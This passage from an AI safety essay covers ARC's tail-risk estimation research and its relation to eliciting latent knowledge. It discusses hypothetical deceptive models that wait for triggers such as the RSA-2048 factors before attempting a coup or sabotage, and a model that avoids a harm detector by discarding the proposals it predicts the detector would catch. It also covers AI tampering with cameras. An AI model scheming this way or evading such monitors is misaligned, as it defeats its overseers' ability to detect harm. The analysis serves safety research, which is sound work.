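Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation-based methods because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the event. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Importance sampling would almost certainly fail to find an input that produces a particular hash, so it would estimate the probability as zero. An estimator that treated the hash as random could calculate the probability easily. Importance sampling would also miss the event in a model that produces it only when given the factors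 of RSA-2048.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how researchers score them. Wu and Hilton used a measure that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, while one ten times too low scores about 6.7. An estimate of zero would score infinity, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a builder would not have.

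Parulekar and Liu repeated the tests in 2026 without this adjustment, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for those same tokens. Its artificial activations are accurate only if their two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that the parts are uncorrelated.

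Their own method works in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies, and repeats with a stricter requirement. If one in ten activations passes each of nine stages, the estimate is (1/10)^9, or one in a billion. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate.

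A builder who fears missing a deceptive M might prefer overestimates too, but the earlier table shows that false alarms can hide the signal. Parulekar and Liu's method also made some severe underestimates, which they traced to an assumed distribution of activations that did not match the real one in its tails. The same problem could affect a readout for catastrophes, which depends entirely on the tails.

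The inputs in these tests were unusually simple because Wu and Hilton chose each token independently of the others. The activation-based methods used only the final layer, whereas probes for knowledge often work best in the middle layers.

### Random networks

After these experiments, ARC turned to simpler networks to find methods that work from the weights and at least match the accuracy of sampling. ARC conjectures that an estimator with a suitable explanation of a network can be as accurate as sampling for the same computation. Given enough computation for N sampling runs, the estimator's squared error should be at most the variance of the output divided by N.

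For rare catastrophes, matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough. If the true probability is 10^-12 and N is a million, the allowed error is the square root of 10^-12/10^6, or 10^-9, which is 1,000 times the probability itself. ARC expects the same methods to do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones, but that remains a hope.

In one of its first successes, ARC found a way to estimate the probability that a random vector lies on the positive side of several randomly chosen planes at once. This is close to the builder's problem. A linear probe with its threshold at zero also divides activation space with a plane, so the estimate gives the probability that several random probes all fire. ARC has no solution yet for planes that come from training, as a real probe's would.

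ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights on normally distributed inputs, without running the networks. An MLP is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and, in this case, replaces negative results with zero.

The method tracks the averages and variances of the activations and how they vary together, in pairs or larger groups. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general approach as alternating between doing part of the calculation exactly and simplifying the result to keep it manageable.

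On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's best methods beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets. In some cases, they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though they were often slower in practice because ARC had not optimised them for the hardware. They did even better on rare events. When an event's probability was 100 times smaller than 1/N, N samples would usually have contained no instance of it, but ARC's methods sometimes estimated the probability to within 30 percent using about as much arithmetic.

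This is good evidence that an estimator can measure a rare event without finding an example of it. But the method depends on the weights being random. ARC explains that the method starts from a bell-curve description and tracks the simplest departures from it, while training can make particular, more complicated departures important. A 20-way connection between M's forecast and a readout could be one of these. ARC plans to gather advice during training and hopes the estimator can use it to determine which departures to track.

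Depth is a problem even for random networks. The ARC paper behind these results, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), leaves open whether any such method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) describes an entry to a public ARC challenge that carries its estimates through 32 layers, using corrections learned from data.

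The paper also names realistic inputs as a key challenge, because its methods need a formula for the input distribution and researchers often have only a collection of examples. A builder estimating how often a frozen readout fires would face all of these difficulties at once, because M would be deep and trained, the readout would also be trained, and the inputs would be engineering requests rather than normally distributed numbers.

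## Whether the estimate inherits the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The claim that tail-risk estimation runs into ELK can mean that the two are the same problem, that a useful estimate requires solving ELK first, or only that both need the same tool, which nobody has yet. Some researchers also claim that good estimates would help with ELK. These claims aren't equally plausible, and a builder deciding what to work on should distinguish between them.

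### Two problems or one

In their simplest forms, estimating the probability of a rare event and eliciting latent knowledge have little in common. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the event was a small language model's choice of a particular next word. Its probability was hard to estimate, even though nobody had to find out what the model knew. The owner of the SmartVault wants to know whether one particular plan leaves the diamond on its pedestal. That question involves no rare event, and a method that calculated the word's probability exactly would not help answer it.

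This contrast is partly why the Alignment Research Center preferred tail-risk estimation. Estimation has a well-defined target and relatively objective success criteria. Wu and Hilton could score every method against a count of how often the word appeared.

A knowledge-relative detector loses both advantages. Suppose C returns 1 when M knows that its refrigerant will cause large-scale harm, and an estimator gives this a probability of one in 10,000. That is common enough to check by sampling, so the builder runs M a million times and expects about 100 such outputs. But counting them requires deciding whether M knew for each of the million outputs, and that is the ELK problem. Freezing a readout makes the count exact again, but it counts how often the readout fires, regardless of what M knew. Until somebody shows that the readout reports M's knowledge, the builder has to choose between an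 exact target and the intended one.

These are different problems, but a builder who chooses a knowledge-relative event has to solve one as part of solving the other. The combination is harder than either alone, because the readout has to be right about individual outputs and the estimator has to work out how often the readout would fire on outputs that nobody will see.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own plan could face the same difficulty as the vault example when choosing what to measure. ARC's 2026 overview calls for a well-defined function, however slow, that scores a model's outputs or perhaps the resulting states of the world. The overview also distinguishes making the world good from making the user think it is good, and describes telling them apart as a real technical problem that ARC's tools would have to deal with.

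### The probability of the signal

David Matolcsi argues that the estimate leads back to ELK even if the detector doesn't use M's knowledge. He considers a scheming model that waits for some signal before acting against its developers. The risk depends on how likely the signal is to appear, which the developers may not know. But the model needs some probability, explicit or implicit, to decide whether waiting is worthwhile. If the developers could read that probability from the model, they would have their estimate.

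A number that a model uses but doesn't report is latent knowledge. Matolcsi sees no real difference between extracting it and extracting the model's belief about the colour of a ball. He also doesn't see how tail-risk estimation techniques would help. They follow a whole distribution of inputs through the network, while the relevant number appears in the one episode where the model plans.

He seems right about that number, but not every dangerous model has one. The model in Hilton's example, which changes its behaviour in 2032, needs only a test for the date and a rule for what to do next. It may never have estimated when inputs that pass the test will arrive, so there may be no belief to extract. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton hopes that a method that examines the model's internals would find the test and the rule, and that removing them would then be fairly easy.

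Even for a model that plans, the risk has two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(signal appears) × P(catastrophe, given the signal),

if M causes no catastrophes without the signal. M may know the probability of the signal better than its developers do. The other factor is a fact about M's behaviour. Developers who learned that M would almost certainly sabotage a factory on seeing the signal would have good reason not to release it, even if they couldn't say when the signal would come. Matolcsi's argument therefore counts heavily against using the estimate as a forecast, but less against using it as an alarm.

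He considers something like the alarm himself. An attacker would look for input distributions on which the estimated risk is high, and developers would train M to lower that estimate, without treating it as a real probability. He finds this promising with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. He is worried about the ambitious version, partly because it is hard to describe a distribution in which every sample looks realistic, and harder still to predict that M will misbehave somewhere in it without being able to point to a case. If the estimates are unreliable, training against them could lower the estimated risk without reducing the actual risk.

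### A lower standard than honesty

Another reply to the claim that ELK must be solved first is that a detector has to do much less than an ELK solution. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reporter that would answer honestly however capable the model became. The detector only has to answer one yes-or-no question, and it can miss most of the harm and still be useful.

Restricting the estimate to one question helps less than it appears to. The vault's owner also has only one question, and the 2021 counterexamples still apply to it. "Would this cause large-scale harm?" is also a very broad question. For the refrigerant, the answer depends on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere, and for the economic policy, it depends on how markets and governments react. A builder could ask and train only about ozone, but that would cover only a harm people had already thought of.

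Being allowed to miss harms helps more. A reporter that is wrong about one plan in a hundred may be useless to the vault's owner, because the system searches many plans and could choose one the reporter gets wrong. But if false alarms are rare enough, a readout can still distinguish a deceptive M from a benign one when it catches only one harmful output in 1,000, and ARC has suggested that catching even one in a million may suffice.

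An ELK reporter that wrongly flagged one safe diamond in 1,000 as stolen would merely annoy the owner. A readout with the same error rate would hide any sign of a rare catastrophe among false alarms. The readout's standard is looser than ELK's for harmful outputs but in practice much stricter for harmless ones, so a builder can't assume that a partial solution to ELK will be good enough.

### A policy that knows what the readout misses

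The lower standard also assumes that M can't limit itself to harms the readout misses. Suppose a deceptive M could propose 1,000 harmful compounds, and the readout would catch 100 of them. If M chooses at random, the readout catches a tenth of its harmful proposals.

Suppose M can predict the readout's result on any compound with 99 percent accuracy. It discards 99 of the 100 compounds that the readout would catch, along with nine of the others by mistake. That leaves 892 compounds, of which the readout catches one. The catch rate has fallen from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent, which might still be enough of a signal. If M's predictions were perfect, the readout would never catch a harmful proposal, and better estimation could not recover the signal.

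The lower standard therefore still works if the policy is good at predicting the readout, but not if it predicts the readout perfectly. How well M can predict it depends on the kind of readout. If the readout questions a copy of M, M is well placed to predict which harms the copy would deny, because both are the same network. A probe should be harder to predict, since M may have no access to the probe's weights and only limited knowledge of its own activations. However, training against the probe could change how M represents its forecast so that the probe no longer detects it, even if M never learns how the probe works. To evade a detector that judges proposals by what caused them, M would have to do harm through the same process that normally produces its safe proposals.

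This argument is mostly theoretical. The nearest experimental evidence is FAR.AI's finding that training a model against a lie detector can make the model either honest or evasive. This shows that the pressure exists, but not that a model could learn every blind spot.

Trying to close the gap by asking M whether it expects this output to get past the readout runs into the same problem. A truthful yes would come close to admitting that the output is catastrophic, but M's expectation is also latent knowledge, and M has the same reasons to hide it. An overseer that knew everything M knows would also know what the readout misses, but building that overseer comes close to solving ELK in full. So the claim that ELK must be solved first is more or less right if M knows exactly what the readout misses, but too strong if M knows less.

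### Guarding the vault with a detector that rarely works

The argument that estimation would help with ELK is based on the Alignment Research Center's 2024 proposal for the vault. Developers have no examples of sophisticated tampering to train on, so they would estimate the probability of tampering that an ordinary detector can catch, and train the AI to lower that probability. They would then be measuring how well the AI generalises instead of relying on it to generalise well.

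Suppose that thieves reach the cameras on one night in 100 under the present AI, and that the detector catches them once in a trillion attempts, as in ARC's example. The detector then fires on 10^-2 × 10^-12 = 10^-14 of nights. With a better AI that let thieves reach the cameras on only one night in a million, it would fire on 10^-18 of nights. No practical test could measure either rate, but developers could use an estimator that distinguished them to decide which AI to keep.

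If the method works, the owners could trust their cameras, so they would have less need to ask the AI what it knows about the diamond. They still would not find out what it knows, so the method would avoid part of ELK without solving it.

The estimate looks strongest against outsiders, because the AI doesn't control their skill and can lower the estimate only by keeping them away from the cameras. ARC also considers an AI that does the tampering itself. That AI could lower the estimate by tampering 10,000 times less often, or it could keep tampering on one night in 100 and leave evidence 10,000 times less often, once in 10^16 attempts. Either change brings the estimate to 10^-18, so the estimate doesn't favour the honest improvement. An AI that tampered without ever leaving evidence would get a perfect score.

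The method also depends on M attempting to tamper. If M rigged the ozone tests, a botched attempt could leave traces. But if the refrigerant passed only because the tests were too short to catch a slow reaction, M would not have tampered with them, and the probability of detectable tampering would be zero even though the refrigerant would still damage the ozone layer. ARC claims only that the approach might work. It also believes that estimation and ELK have deeper connections, which it left for a possible later post.

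### The tool that both problems need

ARC hopes to solve both eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and tail-risk estimation with explanations of how a network produces its behaviour. For ELK, ARC looks for the reason behind correlations in a model's output, and it thinks the approach that finds gliders in the Game of Life would work just as well for finding a "strawberry" in a model of quantum physics. For tail-risk estimation, an explanation would identify for the estimator which parts of the network depend on one another.

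Paul Christiano gives an example in *Returning to ARC* (2026) where the two uses are almost the same. Suppose developers can explain mechanistically why a model's predictions are accurate in training. If the explanation is that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained, they can predict that its accuracy will fall after release. They would have estimated a failure they had never observed, and also learned that the model's answers could not be trusted.

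Christiano also expects explanations to help because developers could define what they want by the causes of an observation instead of by the observation itself. The vault's owner needs this because they care about the diamond, not the footage. ARC has not spent much time on this recently because Christiano thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

This is a sensible reason for ARC to work on explanations first, but it doesn't show that everybody else has to wait for them. Importance sampling can already estimate the probability of some rare events without explaining anything, and training for honesty already gets some hidden facts out of models. One critic of ARC's plan accepted that its ideas about explanations were useful, but saw little evidence that they should be the foundation for everything else. He compared the plan with Stephen Wolfram's attempt to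 build physics on cellular automata. Hilton replied that he was comfortable defending a mathematical approach to explanation in general, but conceded that ARC had sometimes concentrated too much on one specific version.

A complete explanation of M would not by itself solve either problem. It might let an estimator calculate how often a given C fires, but the builder would still have to choose C. For ELK, someone would still have to distinguish the innocent reasons an output looks safe from the other reasons.

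### The factors of RSA-2048

Even a builder with a perfect detector would depend on M's knowledge, because that knowledge also enters the estimate through the input distribution D. The clearest case is Christiano's example of a model that attempts a coup once it has seen and checked the prime factors of RSA-2048.

Suppose C catches every such attempt and never raises a false alarm. Each factor is probably about 1,024 bits long, so a tester's random guess has less than one chance in 10^300 of being right. Matolcsi expects that any training signal from such a small probability would be lost in the noise, and M would keep its plan. But computers may one day be powerful enough to factor the number. The result would be in the news, and the factors could appear in thousands of M's prompts on the same day.

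ARC considers widening D by adding noise to the training inputs, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the limit, every possible input is equally likely, so D includes any catastrophic input that exists. But the factors would be as improbable as before, and most catastrophic inputs in D might be gibberish that no user would type.

Hilton's better suggestion is to describe the inputs without producing any. His example in *Low Probability Estimation* is the set of all inputs that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros. A tester could similarly specify "prompts that contain two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048". This description is exact, even though nobody can write such a prompt today. An estimator could assume that M's check succeeds and work out what M does next, and the estimated probability of catastrophe would rise from almost 0 to almost 1. A red team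 can't do this, because it needs the prompt itself.

The tester still has to think of RSA-2048, and M could have chosen any other puzzle that it expects somebody to solve. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also mentions a prediction about the future based on "arcane sociological principles", which no tester is likely to guess. ARC hopes to understand the inputs as well as M does, which would cover such cases. For a model that plans, however, this again means extracting the number that Matolcsi described.

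How much of ELK the estimate requires depends on where M's trigger is stored. If training fixed the factors of RSA-2048 as the trigger, M's weights must contain a way to recognise them. An explanation of the network could expose that check without anyone having to find out what M believes about the future of computing. Hilton cautions that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a network contains a backdoor, so someone may have to point the backdoor out to the estimator.

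A capable M might instead choose its trigger after release by reasoning about politics for a few pages and picking an event it considers likely. Its weights would contain the ability to make this forecast but not the forecast itself, so the estimator would have to reproduce the reasoning or get the forecast from M.

### Ordinary inputs

Unknown inputs can also make the estimate wrong when no model is scheming. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves only if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the three are independent, the probability that a prompt has all of them is (2/10,000)³, or eight in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. Even if the real probability were a million times higher, the sample would still have about a 92 percent chance of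 containing no prompt with all three.

The connection between the properties is a fact about users, so we can't expect an estimator to find it in M's weights. ARC's position was that an estimator should use any such connection that M has learned, but doesn't need information that M lacks. Matolcsi thinks this standard is reasonable but limiting. M usually won't have learned how often users will provoke it, so an estimate that only has to meet this standard won't be much use for predicting ordinary misbehaviour.

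The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview accepts that some facts about inputs have to come from samples, since nobody can deduce, for example, how often people ask for help with homework rather than with relationships. It argues that samples are safe for this purpose, though not for judging M, because training has optimised M's weights to look good to people and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the rest of the world in that way. If the data come from a simple family of distributions, an estimator can use samples to infer the distribution and then calculate M's average behaviour mechanistically.

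That works for questions about homework, but not for a deliberate trigger. Although real-world inputs aren't chosen to fool the tester, a deceptive M can pick a trigger that no sample has yet contained.

### Making the whole problem formal

A builder could try to keep M's knowledge out of the definition of a catastrophe by putting M between a network that generates its inputs and a fixed network that judges its outputs. The probability of a catastrophe is then a purely mathematical quantity.

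Matolcsi argued that ARC couldn't avoid dealing with facts that a model simply picks up from data, and he asked Hilton for an example of a worthwhile goal that didn't involve such facts. After talking to others, Hilton replied that Matolcsi was basically right about realistic alignment applications. The only candidate they had found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined distribution, and they did not find it especially compelling.

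Hilton gave three reasons. First, M would still have learned from real data, so ARC would have to explain only what mattered to the formal event, not everything behind M's performance. Second, it was unclear whether ARC could explain even a formal event without using facts about the data. Third, an estimate restricted to formal inputs and events would have limited value. He did not think the problem of real data was harder than explaining networks, and he expected the data problem to become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of an explanation. But he moved towards Matolcsi's view that ARC should, to some extent, work on both problems at once.

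In a separate exchange, Matolcsi agreed that a catastrophe detector is appealing partly because it makes an interesting question fully formal, but he doubted that this would help much. If M searches the web or talks to people, its behaviour no longer depends only on the three networks. ARC's method has to start while M is learning to predict real text, and he could not see what formal statement the method would explain at that stage. He also worried that the method would waste effort explaining the network that generates the inputs.

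Another participant answered the last point by suggesting that developers explain the generator while they train it, which would take a little extra effort, but agreed that this raises the question of real data again. Matolcsi concluded that a formal input distribution "just passes the buck" to the generator, since something has to learn from the real world.

Even if the event and the inputs are defined exactly, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still uses M's knowledge to decide how good an estimate has to be. ARC acknowledges that estimating such probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case probably doesn't exist. It therefore aims for estimates that are competitive with M or with the process that trained M, which means the standard depends on the information available to M or its training process. If M sometimes deliberately decides to cause a catastrophe,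 ARC hopes that there is some information the estimator could use to notice this.

### What each detector has to solve

The choice of detector determines how much of the ELK problem a builder faces when judging outputs. The table does not cover inputs, where all five types face the same problem. Even with an outside detector, the estimator can miss the danger if M is waiting for something nobody else expects.

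| Detector | What its verdict uses | The part of ELK it must solve |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside** | The output, experiments on it and the judgement of a separate system | None, provided that the judge doesn't have to trust M. It will miss harms that only M understands. |
| **Questioned** | M's answers about the consequences of its output | Getting an honest answer to one very broad question, including in cases where people would believe the wrong answer. |
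| **Probed** | M's activations | Finding M's own forecast, not its prediction of what people would think, and recognising it for harms that nobody could label. |
| **Judged by cause** | Whether the usual reasons for a safe-looking output apply to this one | Separating new but innocent reasons from tampering. It doesn't have to put M's beliefs into words. |
| **Followed through training** | Information recorded as M learned it | Capturing everything relevant that M learned and working out when it implies harm. People don't have to be able to read the record. |
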